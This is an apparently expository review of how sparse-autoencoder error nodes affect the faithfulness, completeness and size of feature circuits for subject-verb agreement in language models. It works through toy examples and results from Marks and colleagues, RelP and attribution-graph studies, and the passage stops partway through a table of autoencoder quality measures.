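# Reconstruction error nodes and the faithfulness of sparse-feature circuits for subject-verb agreement

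## Agreement, sparse autoencoders and the error node

In English, a present-tense verb matches its subject in number, as in "the parent is" and "the parents are". Linguists call this subject-verb agreement. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody programs the agreement rule into it, but after training it usually gives the correct verb form the higher probability, even in awkward sentences. Agreement has become a standard test case for researchers studying how these networks work internally, partly because the right answer is undisputed and partly because changing one noun is enough to reverse it.

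One way to explain subject-verb agreement in a language model is to find a circuit, a small set of connected parts inside the model that together produce the behaviour. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits for agreement made of features. These are directions in the model's internal activity that a separately trained network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), picks out, and people can often give them a label such as "plural noun". An SAE never reconstructs the activity exactly, so the paper keeps whatever the SAE misses in the circuit as error nodes, which have no labels. How well the circuit explains agreement therefore depends on how much of the behaviour comes from nodes that nobody can interpret.

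### The task

The sentences go back to Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, who generated them from templates instead of collecting them from real text, so that familiar word combinations would not give the answer away. Marks and colleagues adapted this material into four templates. Each example is a pair of sentence openings, a clean input and a counterfactual input, which differ only in the number of the subject. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reused the benchmark and give a pair for each template. (In their last pair the plural "secretaries" stands on both sides, evidently a slip for "secretary".)

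| Template | Clean input | Verb | Counterfactual input | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

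Three of the templates contain a noun that is not the subject of the missing verb. Linguists call this noun an attractor because the verb can wrongly agree with it, as in "the key to the cabinets are". The attractor is the same in both halves of a pair, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would give "the athlete that the managers like" and "the athletes that the managers like" the same verb and get one of them wrong.

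The templates also differ in whether the subject is next to the verb. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older model, had two mechanisms for agreement, one of which was active only when the subject and verb were adjacent. This is a reason to doubt that one circuit handles all four templates.

The circuit has to account for a single number, the metric m, which is the log probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.20 after "The parents" and "is" a probability of 0.01, then m is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3. When m is zero, the two forms are equally likely. Arora and colleagues use the difference of logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. This equals m because the normalising constant cancels in the subtraction.

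### Where the activations come from

At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers, that it updates layer by layer. A layer has two components. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms what is present at one position, without looking at the others. Each component adds its output to the vector, so that after layer i

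r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the attention output and m(i) the MLP output (not to be confused with the metric m). The running sum r is the residual stream, and later layers take their input from it.

With this layout, agreement requires the model to move information between tokens. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of the model Pythia-1b, says that a minimal circuit must first recognise and store the subject's grammatical number. In "The athlete that the managers like", that number becomes available at "athlete", but the model predicts the main verb, which comes next, four tokens later at "like". Only attention can carry information across that gap.

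Marks and colleagues worked with two models, Pythia-70M, a small research model with six layers, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 26. They placed SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, and in Pythia on the token embeddings as well. (Gemma's SAEs, from a ready-made collection called Gemma Scope, sit at slightly different points: the attention ones take the input to the attention layer's last projection, and the MLP ones the output of a normalisation step after the MLP.)

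### What the autoencoder leaves over

An SAE takes an activation vector x and rewrites it as

x = x̂ + ε, with x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b.

Each feature v is a unit vector, and each f is that feature's activation on the current token, which is zero or positive. The vector b is a fixed bias. The dictionary has far more features than x has coordinates (64 times as many for the Pythia SAEs), but most activations are zero on any one token. The vector ε is the reconstruction error, x − x̂.

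To get the activations, the Pythia SAEs subtract b from x, multiply by a matrix of learned weights, add a second learned bias and set every negative result to zero. Marks and colleagues trained them on about two billion tokens of text to minimise

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The squared error pushes the reconstruction towards x. The other term penalizes the code in proportion to its total activation, which keeps it sparse, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

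A case with three coordinates and four features makes the arithmetic visible. Let x = (3, 2, 1.5) and b = (0, 0.4, 0.2), and let the features be

- v₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- v₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8)
- v₃ = (0, 0.8, −0.6)
- v₄ = (−0.6, 0, 0.8).

Suppose the encoder measures how far x − b = (3, 1.6, 1.3) extends along each feature and then subtracts 0.5. The extents are 3, 2, 0.5 and −0.76. After the subtraction, and with negative values set to zero, the activations are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is then

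x̂ = 2.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + b = (2.5, 1.3, 1.4),

and the error is ε = x − x̂ = (0.5, 0.7, 0.1).

This SAE could rebuild x perfectly with activations of 3, 2, 0.5 and 0. But with λ = 1, that perfect code has a loss of 5.5, all from the sparsity term, while the imperfect code has a loss of 4.75, with 0.75 from squared error and 4 from the sparsity term. The error comes from the sparsity penalty, so longer training on the same objective would not remove it.

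In the toy case, the error is 0.5v₁ + 0.5v₂ + 0.5v₃. The SAE detected the first two features but underestimated each by 0.5, and it missed the third entirely because that feature's activation fell below the cut-off. The error in a real model can't be broken down this way because the true directions are unknown, and some of them may not be in the dictionary at all.

### How the error becomes a node

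The obvious thing to do with ε would be to throw it away and run the model on x̂. Marks and colleagues instead put both parts back. At each site where there is an SAE they interrupt the model's forward pass, its computation from input to output, and replace x by

f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

This sum equals x, so every later layer receives the same input as before and the output does not change. But a researcher can now overwrite a single feature, such as f₁, or overwrite ε, without changing the other terms. In the toy case, lowering f₁ from 2.5 to 1 while keeping ε changes the activation from (3, 2, 1.5) to (1.5, 2, 1.5). Setting ε to zero instead leaves the reconstruction, (2.5, 1.3, 1.4). An error node is the whole of ε at one site and one token position, treated as a single unit.

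The scores below depend on gradients, which give the rate at which m changes when some quantity inside the model changes slightly. The software computes ε by subtracting x̂ from x, so if f₁ rises by 0.1, the first coordinate of x̂ rises by 0.1, the first coordinate of ε falls by 0.1, and their sum stays the same. Every feature would then seem to have no influence on m. To prevent this, Marks and colleagues have the software treat ε as a constant while it computes the gradients of the features. This also blocks part of the route by which gradients reach earlier layers, so they copy the gradient at the rebuilt activation straight back to the original one.

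### One number against thousands

A feature node is one number. An error node is a vector. On the residual stream it has 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, the full width of the model. (The error nodes of Gemma's attention SAEs are as wide as the input to the projection, which need not be the same.)

For Gemma, Marks and colleagues chose the SAEs whose average number of active features per token was closest to 100. A typical residual-stream site therefore has roughly a hundred non-zero feature activations and one error node. The error node contains 2,304 numbers, some twenty times as many as all the active features together, and replacing it changes them all in a single step.

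Circuit size is nevertheless measured in nodes. A 100-node circuit in Gemma-2-2B with ten residual-stream error nodes contains 90 numbers that one can try to label and 23,040 that one cannot, yet its size is still 100. Marks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling error nodes high-dimensional and coarse-grained and saying that a fair comparison with neurons (in their usage, mostly single coordinates of a component's output) is not possible. *RelP* (2025), which tests a different scoring method on the same task, likewise calls error nodes "fundamentally different from single neurons". Both papers therefore also measure circuits with the error nodes removed.

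Counting token positions separately also increases the number of nodes. In template sentences, the word at a given position always plays the same role, so Marks and colleagues treat a feature or an SAE error at two positions as two nodes, each with its own score. In their circuit for openings like "The girls that the assistants hate", the error of one residual-stream SAE appears at both "girls" and "that". Pythia-70M has 19 SAE sites, so each token position has 19 possible error nodes, alongside more than 600,000 possible feature nodes, nearly all of them inactive. For ordinary text, where positions have no fixed role, they add up a feature's effects over all positions and count it once.

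### Scoring the nodes

To decide which nodes belong in the circuit, one needs a measure of how much each of them matters. The usual choice is the indirect effect. Run the model on the clean input, but give node a the value a′ that it has on the counterfactual input, and see how far m moves:

IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to a′) − m(clean input).

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis in statistics, and Finlayson and colleagues had already applied it to individual neurons in their study of agreement. They measured the relative change in the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities, whereas Marks and colleagues measure the difference in m. With m defined as correct minus wrong, a node that carries the subject's number has a negative indirect effect, because swapping it pushes the model towards the other verb. Marks and colleagues subtract the two verbs in the opposite order when they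 search for circuits, which reverses only the sign of the effect, so the helpful nodes are positive in their diagrams.

Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node, which is hopeless with hundreds of thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, by pretending that m responds to each node along a straight line:

IE(a) ≈ ∇m(a) · (a′ − a).

Here ∇m(a) is the gradient of m at the node's clean value. The formula multiplies two numbers for a feature and takes the dot product of two vectors for an error node. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for the whole model.

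Back to the toy case. Suppose the activation on the counterfactual input is (1.5, 0.9, 1.7), and that the gradient of m with respect to the activation is (0.4, 0.5, −0.2). The same SAE then gives these scores:

| Node | Clean value | Counterfactual value | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.60 |
| Feature 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Error | (0.5, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.5, −0.1, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.5, −0.2) | −0.52 |

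The error makes up about 6% of the squared length of x − b, which is comparable to the 1–15% of variance that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported for their Pythia SAEs in the preprint of *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Yet the error accounts for 44% of the summed scores, because v₃, the direction that the SAE dropped, happens to reverse between the two inputs. The numbers in this example are invented, and the error might matter far less or more in a real model. But the length of an error vector does not determine its influence on m, so a researcher has to measure both.

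A straight line can mislead badly when m levels off. Suppose m rises one for one with a feature's activation up to 1 and is flat from there on, and suppose the activation is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual. The true effect of the swap is −1. At 3, however, the slope is zero, so attribution patching gives a score of zero. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope over several points between the two values:

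IE(a) ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇m(αa + (1 − α)a′) · (a′ − a), with α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N.

Marks and colleagues use N = 10, which puts four of the ten points on the rising stretch. The average slope is 0.4 and the score is −1.2, which is close but not exact. Computing time grows with N. It also grows with the depth of the model, because nodes that feed into one another need separate passes.

Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate for most features and errors, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients throughout. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a LessWrong post with self-described preliminary results, returned to attribution patching, which needs less compute. It compared attribution scores with true indirect effects for residual-stream error nodes in Gemma-2-2B, at two token positions in sentences with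 a relative clause. The two agreed almost perfectly, except in some stretches where the scores stayed flat while the true effect varied. Attribution patching therefore seems accurate enough for those nodes.

In the last step, Marks and colleagues average each node's score over all the sentence pairs and keep the node if the absolute value of that average exceeds a node threshold, T. In the toy case, T = 0.1 keeps feature 1 and the error but drops feature 2, so only one of the circuit's two nodes is readable. On Pythia-70M, the same threshold leaves 86 nodes for agreement across a relative clause. They filter the edges between nodes in a similar way, using a weight that estimates how much m would change if the earlier node took its counterfactual value and acted only through its direct influence on the later one. Lowering T adds nodes, both features and errors, so the same scores can produce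 circuits ranging from a handful of nodes to thousands. To compare these circuits, researchers use faithfulness, roughly the fraction of m that a circuit reproduces on its own, and completeness, the same fraction for everything outside the circuit.

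## How faithfulness, completeness and the error share are measured

To put a number on faithfulness, Marks and colleagues average m over a set of sentences while every node outside the circuit C has a fixed, uninformative value. If m(C) is this average, then

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every node has its uninformative value. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model. A score of 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit at all.

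Mean ablation replaces a node's value with an uninformative one, the node's average over the dataset at the same token position. In openings like "The girls that the assistants hate", a feature at "girls" gets its average activation over all the singular and plural nouns in that position. Later layers still receive activity typical of a subject noun, but it no longer indicates whether the noun is singular or plural. Averaging over all positions would mix the nouns with words like "the" and "that", which would disrupt much more than the information about grammatical number.

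### Why the empty circuit is the zero point

When every node has its average value, the last layer's activity is the same for every sentence in the template, and so is the output. The model then has a fixed preference, say 1 in favour of "is" over "are". If three-quarters of the test sentences need "is", m is 1 on those and −1 on the others, so its average is 0.5 even though the model has no information about the subject. Marks and colleagues describe this as the model's "prior" performance, reached with information about the task but not about the particular input.

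Suppose m averages 3 for the whole model and 2.5 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then (2.5 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.8. Dividing 2.5 by 3 would give 0.83, which looks similar, but on that scale the empty circuit would score 0.17 for doing nothing. (With equal numbers of "is" and "are" sentences, the fixed preference would cancel out and m(∅) would be zero.)

Mean ablation preserves whatever is the same in every sentence. A feature that signals that a verb is due might have much the same activation in all the examples. Replacing it with its average then changes almost nothing, so the circuit can omit it with little effect on its score. Zero ablation would remove the feature entirely and lower the score of a circuit that omitted it. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a LessWrong post, points out this difference. Scores under mean ablation therefore reflect how the model distinguishes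 singular from plural, not how it predicts that a verb comes next. For error nodes, too, mean ablation removes only the part of the error that varies between sentences.

Faithfulness can exceed 1. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* describes neurons in Pythia-1b that promote the correct verb and others that seem to oppose it. A circuit without the opposing neurons could give the correct verb a larger advantage than the full model does. Omissions can also cancel out, so a circuit that lacks one node that adds 0.5 to m and another that subtracts 0.5 may still have a faithfulness of 1.

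Marks and colleagues score each circuit on sentence pairs that they did not use to find it. Those pairs contain different words, which is a problem in the early layers, where nodes tend to respond to specific tokens. The published scores therefore exclude the first third of the circuit, including its error nodes.

### Completeness, where low is good

A circuit can reproduce the behaviour and still omit parts of the model that do the same work. To look for such parts, Marks and colleagues ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and apply the same formula to what remains:

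completeness(C) = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

The name "completeness" is misleading, because a low value is good and the ideal is 0. If ablating the example circuit leaves m at 1, the circuit's completeness is (1 − 0.5)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.2, which means the rest of the model can produce a fifth of the effect without it.

Here the two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, add up to 1, but they don't have to. Both are 1 if the circuit and its complement can each do the whole task alone, and both are 0 if neither works without the other. A completeness of 0 therefore shows that the model needs the circuit, but not that the circuit contains everything the model needs. For example, if all the information about number has to pass through a single node, that node on its own would have a completeness of 0.

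### The original test

The faithfulness and completeness scores come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small. The model had to finish sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the name that occurs only once. The circuit consisted of attention heads, units that run in parallel within an attention layer. The metric F was the average difference between the logits of the correct name and the repeated name.

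Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as a distance, |F(M) − F(C)|, so smaller values were better. The model's F was 3.56 and the circuit's was within 0.46 of it. They report that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. They did not subtract a baseline for the empty circuit.

Wang and colleagues added a completeness test because of an unexpected result. Three heads in the circuit copy the correct name to the output, but knocking out all three reduced F by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A circuit without these backup heads could be faithful and still leave out part of how the model can do the task.

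They therefore asked that the circuit and the model stay similar under damage. For every subset K of the circuit's nodes, the incompleteness score

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. Their illustration is a model with two identical pathways, either of which is enough. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if K is that pathway, its removal leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model carries on with the other pathway, and the score is large.

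If K is the whole circuit, the formula becomes |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|, which is the numerator of the later completeness score (apart from the sign). If K is empty, it becomes |F(C) − F(M)|, the original faithfulness measure. Marks and colleagues thus test only the two extremes, removing nothing and removing the whole circuit. Testing every subset would be infeasible, because a circuit with 20 nodes already has over a million subsets and feature circuits often have hundreds of nodes.

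Some problems show up only in between, though. Suppose that agreement needs a node s, which finds the subject, and then either a node a or a backup b, which passes on its number:

m = 4 × s × max(a, b).

Each node is 1 in the intact model and 0 when ablated. The circuit {s, a} has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is 0, because b has no effect without s. Both scores are perfect. If a is removed, the circuit's m drops to 0, but the model's m stays at 4 because b still supplies the number. If b is an error node, a circuit made entirely of readable features gets these scores even though the model could do the same job through an error node.

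The GPT-2 results suggest that such gaps may be common. Wang and colleagues found small incompleteness scores when they tested random subsets of their circuit and whole classes of heads with the same function. But when they built subsets one head at a time to maximize the score, they found scores as high as 3.09, close to the model's entire logit difference of 3.56. They also tested a naive circuit that lacked the backup heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but its scores on random subsets and classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. Both circuits did similarly badly under the step-by-step search. A good score on the whole circuit alone is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

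### Measuring the error share

Neither faithfulness nor completeness separates error nodes from features, so another measure is needed to find out how much of the agreement effect depends on errors. The one that requires the least computation reuses the attribution scores that selected the circuit. It is the sum of the error nodes' absolute scores divided by the sum of the absolute scores of all nodes.

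The error share depends on which nodes the total includes. Suppose a model has 10 error nodes scoring 0.3 each, 20 features scoring 0.2 each and 400 features scoring 0.01 each. The errors make up 3 out of 11, or 27%. If the total includes only nodes scoring above 0.1, they make up 3 out of 7, or 43%. A threshold tends to raise the share because each error node gets one score for its whole vector, while the features at the same site must pass the threshold individually. The share also depends on whether the total uses absolute or signed scores. Two error nodes with scores of 0.6 and −0.6 add 1.2 to a sum of absolute values and nothing to a signed sum.

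A more direct approach is to remove the error nodes from the circuit and recompute its faithfulness. Marks and colleagues do this once for all error nodes and once for only those of the attention and MLP SAEs, and *RelP* repeats both tests. If faithfulness falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the errors account for 0.2 of the model's effect, or a quarter of what the circuit explained. Removal measures the model's behavior without the errors, which a gradient can only estimate, but part of the fall may come from disruption rather than lost information about grammatical number.

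In the reverse test, Marks and colleagues ablate nodes of the circuit but leave every SAE error in place. They then check whether the model still chooses the correct verb form, as it should if the errors alone carry the subject's number.

### Anthropic's path scores

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use another approach, which requires no ablation. They draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt. Instead of SAEs, they use transcoders, similar networks that predict an MLP's output from the model's activity before that MLP. An error node in these graphs is the true MLP output minus the transcoders' prediction. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) apply the method to agreement in *circuit-tracer*, which describes a software library for making such graphs. The paper opens with a graph for Gemma-2-2B on "The keys on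 the cabinet". They warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes.

Each edge in the graph gives the direct effect of one node on a later feature or on the output. To get exact values, Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns and normalisation fixed at the values they have on the prompt. The input to each feature is then simply the sum of its incoming edges. For the scores, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, then

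B = A + A² + A³ + …

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. The strength of a path is the product of its edges.

The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at a token of the prompt. At each node, the walk moves to one of the node's inputs, with a probability equal to the strength of the edge. Walks that don't reach the prompt end at an error node, because error nodes have no inputs in these graphs. The score is therefore the share of end-to-end influence that runs entirely through features.

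Their completeness score measures single steps instead of whole paths. It is the average fraction of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than errors, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. A high value is good. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives both definitions and applies the two scores to whole conversations. This completeness score is largely unrelated to the score of the same name for agreement circuits.

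The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows with path length. Suppose a path has three steps, and at each step 80% of the input comes from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, because that is the non-error fraction at every node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

Ameisen and colleagues compare per-layer transcoders, whose features write to only one layer, with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers. Their example comes from an 18-layer research model that completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone".

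| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer transcoder and the per-layer transcoders have nearly equal completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78. Their replacement scores probably differ because their paths differ in length. On a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path of 2.3 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, which is close to the actual replacement scores.

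To make a graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues prune its less influential nodes and then count them as errors, which lowers completeness. One of their graphs has a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.58 with 27, though the transcoder is no worse in the smaller graph. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the versions of these scores on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, give credit only to features that belong to a group. Readers therefore need to know whether a score comes from the unpruned graph before they treat it as an error share.

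Even then, the share includes more than the errors' own contribution. Features at the subject noun might largely determine an error two layers later, but the walk stops at the error and attributes none of the effect that passed through it to those features.

### When features and errors act together

A model with one feature f and one error e is enough to compare these measures. Let both be 1 on the clean input, and 0 on the counterfactual input or when ablated. Suppose first that their contributions add:

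m = 2.8f + 1.2e.

The intact model has m = 4. The attribution scores are −2.8 for the feature f and −1.2 for the error e, or 70% and 30% of the total, so the error share is 30%. Removing the error lowers m to 2.8, so faithfulness falls from 1 to 0.7. The error share would be the same in an attribution graph, where the output would get 70% of its input from f and 30% from e. The replacement score would also be 0.7, as long as f traces back to the prompt without passing through an error.

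Now suppose that they multiply:

m = 4fe.

The intact model still has m = 4, but removing either node reduces m to 0. The gradient with respect to f is 4e, which is 4 on the clean input, so the feature's attribution score is −4. The error's score is also −4. Each score equals the full effect, so each node has a share of 100%, and the shares sum to 200%. Marks and colleagues' version of integrated gradients gives the same scores because it varies one node while keeping the other at its clean value.

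The removal tests now give conflicting results. Faithfulness is 0 when the error is removed, which suggests that the errors account for all of m. But m is also 0 when the feature is ablated and the error is kept, which suggests that the errors contribute nothing to it.

The RelP method, which Arora and colleagues use to score nodes, makes the shares sum to 100% by halving the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. This preserves the total score from layer to layer, a property also called completeness, though in a different sense. In the toy model, the feature and the error would then get 2 each. This even split is a convention, however, and removing the error would still lower the output by 4.

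Attribution graphs can give still other error shares. Suppose the multiplication happens in attention, where f is the content that moves between tokens and e helps determine the attention pattern. The method holds that pattern fixed, so it attributes the whole effect to f and the error share is zero. If f and e instead feed equally into a later feature that becomes active only when both are present, the graph attributes half the effect to each.

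Agreement could well involve such products. Attention, which brings the subject's number to the verb, multiplies the content of each earlier position by a weight. If readable features carry "plural" while a reconstruction error helps direct attention to the subject, predicting the correct verb depends on both together.

There is also the case in which either node is enough, m = 4 × max(f, e). Removing the error then costs nothing, although the error could produce the whole effect alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the three arrangements ADDER, AND and OR gates. It tells them apart by combining two kinds of intervention: noising, which spoils part of an intact model, and denoising, which restores part of a spoiled one. For the toy models, the two tests on the error node give:

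| Test | 2.8f + 1.2e (ADDER) | 4fe (AND) | 4 × max(f, e) (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect lost when only e is missing | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Effect present when only e is intact | 30% | 0% | 100% |

Only the ADDER column contains one number that could serve as the error's share. When features and errors act jointly, no single percentage measures how much agreement passes through the errors, so any percentage should be reported with the test used. Reporting the results of both tests would at least show which case applies.

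### The same information at several layers

Attribution shares can mislead even when no two nodes interact in this way, because what one layer writes to the residual stream stays there for later layers unless something cancels it. If the SAEs at several successive layers all miss the direction that carries the subject's number, the same information appears in each layer's error node.

Suppose the residual stream carries the subject's number unchanged through six layers, and m depends only on the residual stream after the sixth. The SAEs at layers 1 and 2 have a feature for the number, but those at layers 3 to 6 don't, so there it is in the error. Replacing any one of these six nodes with its counterfactual value changes the number that reaches the output, so each node has the full effect, say −4. The scores sum to −24, of which the errors contribute −16, or 67%. With SAEs only at layers 2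 and 3, the error share in the same model would be 50%.

Removing all the error nodes at once avoids counting the same effect several times. In this example, it gives an error share of 100% with either set of SAEs, because information about grammatical number can't get past layer 3. But removing the features also destroys the whole effect, because that information then can't get past layer 2 (or layer 1 in the six-layer version).

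Attribution graphs are less exposed to this problem because their error nodes belong to MLP outputs, which are what each layer adds. A single edge can also run from the layer that writes information to a much later layer that reads it. Repetition can still occur when successive MLPs write similar content. Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven consisting entirely of "Copenhagen" features when they used per-layer transcoders on a prompt about capitals. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1.

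In a real model, the repetition is unlikely to be exact. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports that number information in Pythia-1b occupies a single dimension, but that this dimension seems to change from layer to layer as MLPs write more number information into the residual stream. If SAEs missed this dimension at successive layers, their errors would overlap but would not be identical, so dividing the summed scores by the number of layers would not correct the count.

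*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* found that ablating the residual-stream error nodes in Gemma-2-2B completely destroyed the model's performance on agreement across a relative clause. Measured by ablation alone, the error share would be 100%. But restoring a narrow group of SAE features in the middle-to-late layers fully repaired the damage. Both results can hold if the errors feed those features, because the information that the verb depends on then passes through both.

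## The view that features explain agreement and the error is a remainder to reduce

Marks and colleagues regard the error as the part of the model that their SAEs have not captured yet. Including it makes their account of the model exact, whereas a circuit built on the reconstructions alone would explain a different and worse model. The scores of the error nodes also show where the SAEs fall short. A better SAE should turn some of this error into features, and the same method will then give a more readable circuit. They treat training better SAEs as a separate problem.

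The exactness is not evidence that the features are good, because an SAE with no features would also give an exact account, with everything in the error. Evidence for the features has to come from experiments. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that an attribution graph's agreement with the model on a given prompt includes whatever the error nodes compute.

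### How small the circuits are

Marks and colleagues searched for circuits of many sizes in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, on all four agreement templates, and plotted each circuit's faithfulness. For comparison, they repeated the search with neurons, meaning single coordinates of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Neuron circuits have no error nodes because the coordinates make up the whole activation.

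| Model | Feature-circuit nodes for most of the performance | Neurons for half of the performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

By this count, features beat neurons by a factor of 15 in the small model and 100 in the larger one. Crowdworkers also found the features easier to interpret. *RelP* repeated the Pythia experiment on three of the templates with a different way of scoring nodes and again got about 100 features against roughly 1,500 neurons. The gap therefore doesn't come from integrated gradients, though it could still be peculiar to this model and these SAEs, which were the same in both papers. (Arora and colleagues later tested other kinds of neurons on the same benchmark.)

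The comparison is flawed because some of the 100 nodes are error nodes, each of which contains many numbers. Three of Pythia-70M's residual-stream error nodes together contain about as many numbers as the 1,500 neurons, and 22 of Gemma-2-2B's contain about as many as the 50,000 neurons.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from the MATS research training programme, goes further and argues that including error nodes makes bad SAEs score better. A worse SAE leaves more of the activation in the error, which counts as one node however much it contains, so the circuit needs fewer nodes to reach a given faithfulness.

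Suppose we apply the SAE with no features to the opening "The athlete that the managers like", and each of the six words is one token. Pythia-70M has 19 SAE sites, so keeping every error node gives a circuit of 19 × 6 = 114 nodes. This circuit is the whole model, so its faithfulness is exactly 1, but nobody can interpret any of it. Gemma-2-2B has 78 sites, which makes 468 nodes. Both numbers are close to the sizes that Marks and colleagues report for their feature circuits. Their circuits do contain many features, but the node count alone doesn't show this.

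### What happens without the errors

Faithfulness fell somewhat when Marks and colleagues removed the errors of the attention and MLP SAEs, and fell severely when they also removed the residual-stream errors. Even the largest circuits then no longer came close to the full model's performance. They describe this result as unsurprising and don't quantify the drop in the text. *RelP* found the same pattern.

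The two kinds of error differ because an attention or MLP output is only what one layer adds to the residual stream, and the rest of the stream bypasses that layer. If the SAE on an MLP output misses the subject's number, later layers can still get it from what earlier layers wrote. Nothing bypasses the residual stream itself, so whatever a residual-stream SAE misses at a position is lost to all later layers at that position, unless the circuit keeps the error or attention retrieves the information again from an earlier position that still has it.

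With the error nodes, the circuits are small and faithful but partly unreadable. Removing the error nodes leaves only readable nodes, but the circuits then fall well short of reproducing the model's behavior, and may miss most of it. This is awkward for the view that features explain agreement. Marks and colleagues can reply that the SAEs are imperfect and that their method should reveal this, but that reply depends on whether better SAEs would close the gap.

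### Ablating features while the errors stay

The completeness results are more favorable to the features. Marks and colleagues found that ablating only a few nodes of a feature circuit eliminated the model's performance on agreement, even when they left every SAE error in place. The same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

An SAE with a poor dictionary would fail this test. If it had no features, there would be nothing to ablate, and the model would still predict the right verb. More generally, if the errors formed a separate route from the subject to the verb, agreement would survive ablating the features. Agreement did not survive, so the errors alone cannot produce it.

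Removing a few features can destroy agreement, and removing the errors can destroy most of it too, if features and errors carry the same information at different layers. In the earlier six-layer example, the first SAEs had a feature for the subject's number, and the later ones left that information in the error. Leaving the error nodes in place only means not overwriting them. Their values still depend on earlier layers, which no longer carry the subject's number once the features are removed.

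Agreement could also need both the features and the errors at the same layer, as in the AND case. Either way, the completeness result shows that agreement needs the features, but it does not show that the errors carry no information about number.

If the chain account is right, it is reasonable to hope that the remainder can be reduced. Better SAEs would supply the missing features and make the whole chain readable without changing the model. They would help much less if the errors do something that no short list of features can express. The agreement experiments don't show which is the case.

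Marks and colleagues have more evidence from a different task. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. On balanced data, the classifier's output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%. They then judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to the profession and set those to zero. Agreement with gender dropped to 54.0%, close to chance, and accuracy on the profession rose to 88.5%. After they retrained the classifier's final layer on the same biased data, agreement with gender was 52.0% and accuracy on the profession was 93.1%.

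The errors were still present during retraining, so if they had carried gender in an easily accessible form, the final layer could have learned to use it again, but apparently it did not. This is only indirect evidence that the errors held little information about gender, because a classifier can also succeed on the biased data by using the profession. The result also may not carry over to grammatical number.

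### How good the autoencoders were

Whether the remainder is small depends on how one measures it. The appendix to Marks and colleagues' paper gives several measures for the Pythia SAEs, with these ranges over the layers:

| SAEs on | Variance explained | Active features per token | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 96% | 3 | 0.17 | 98% |
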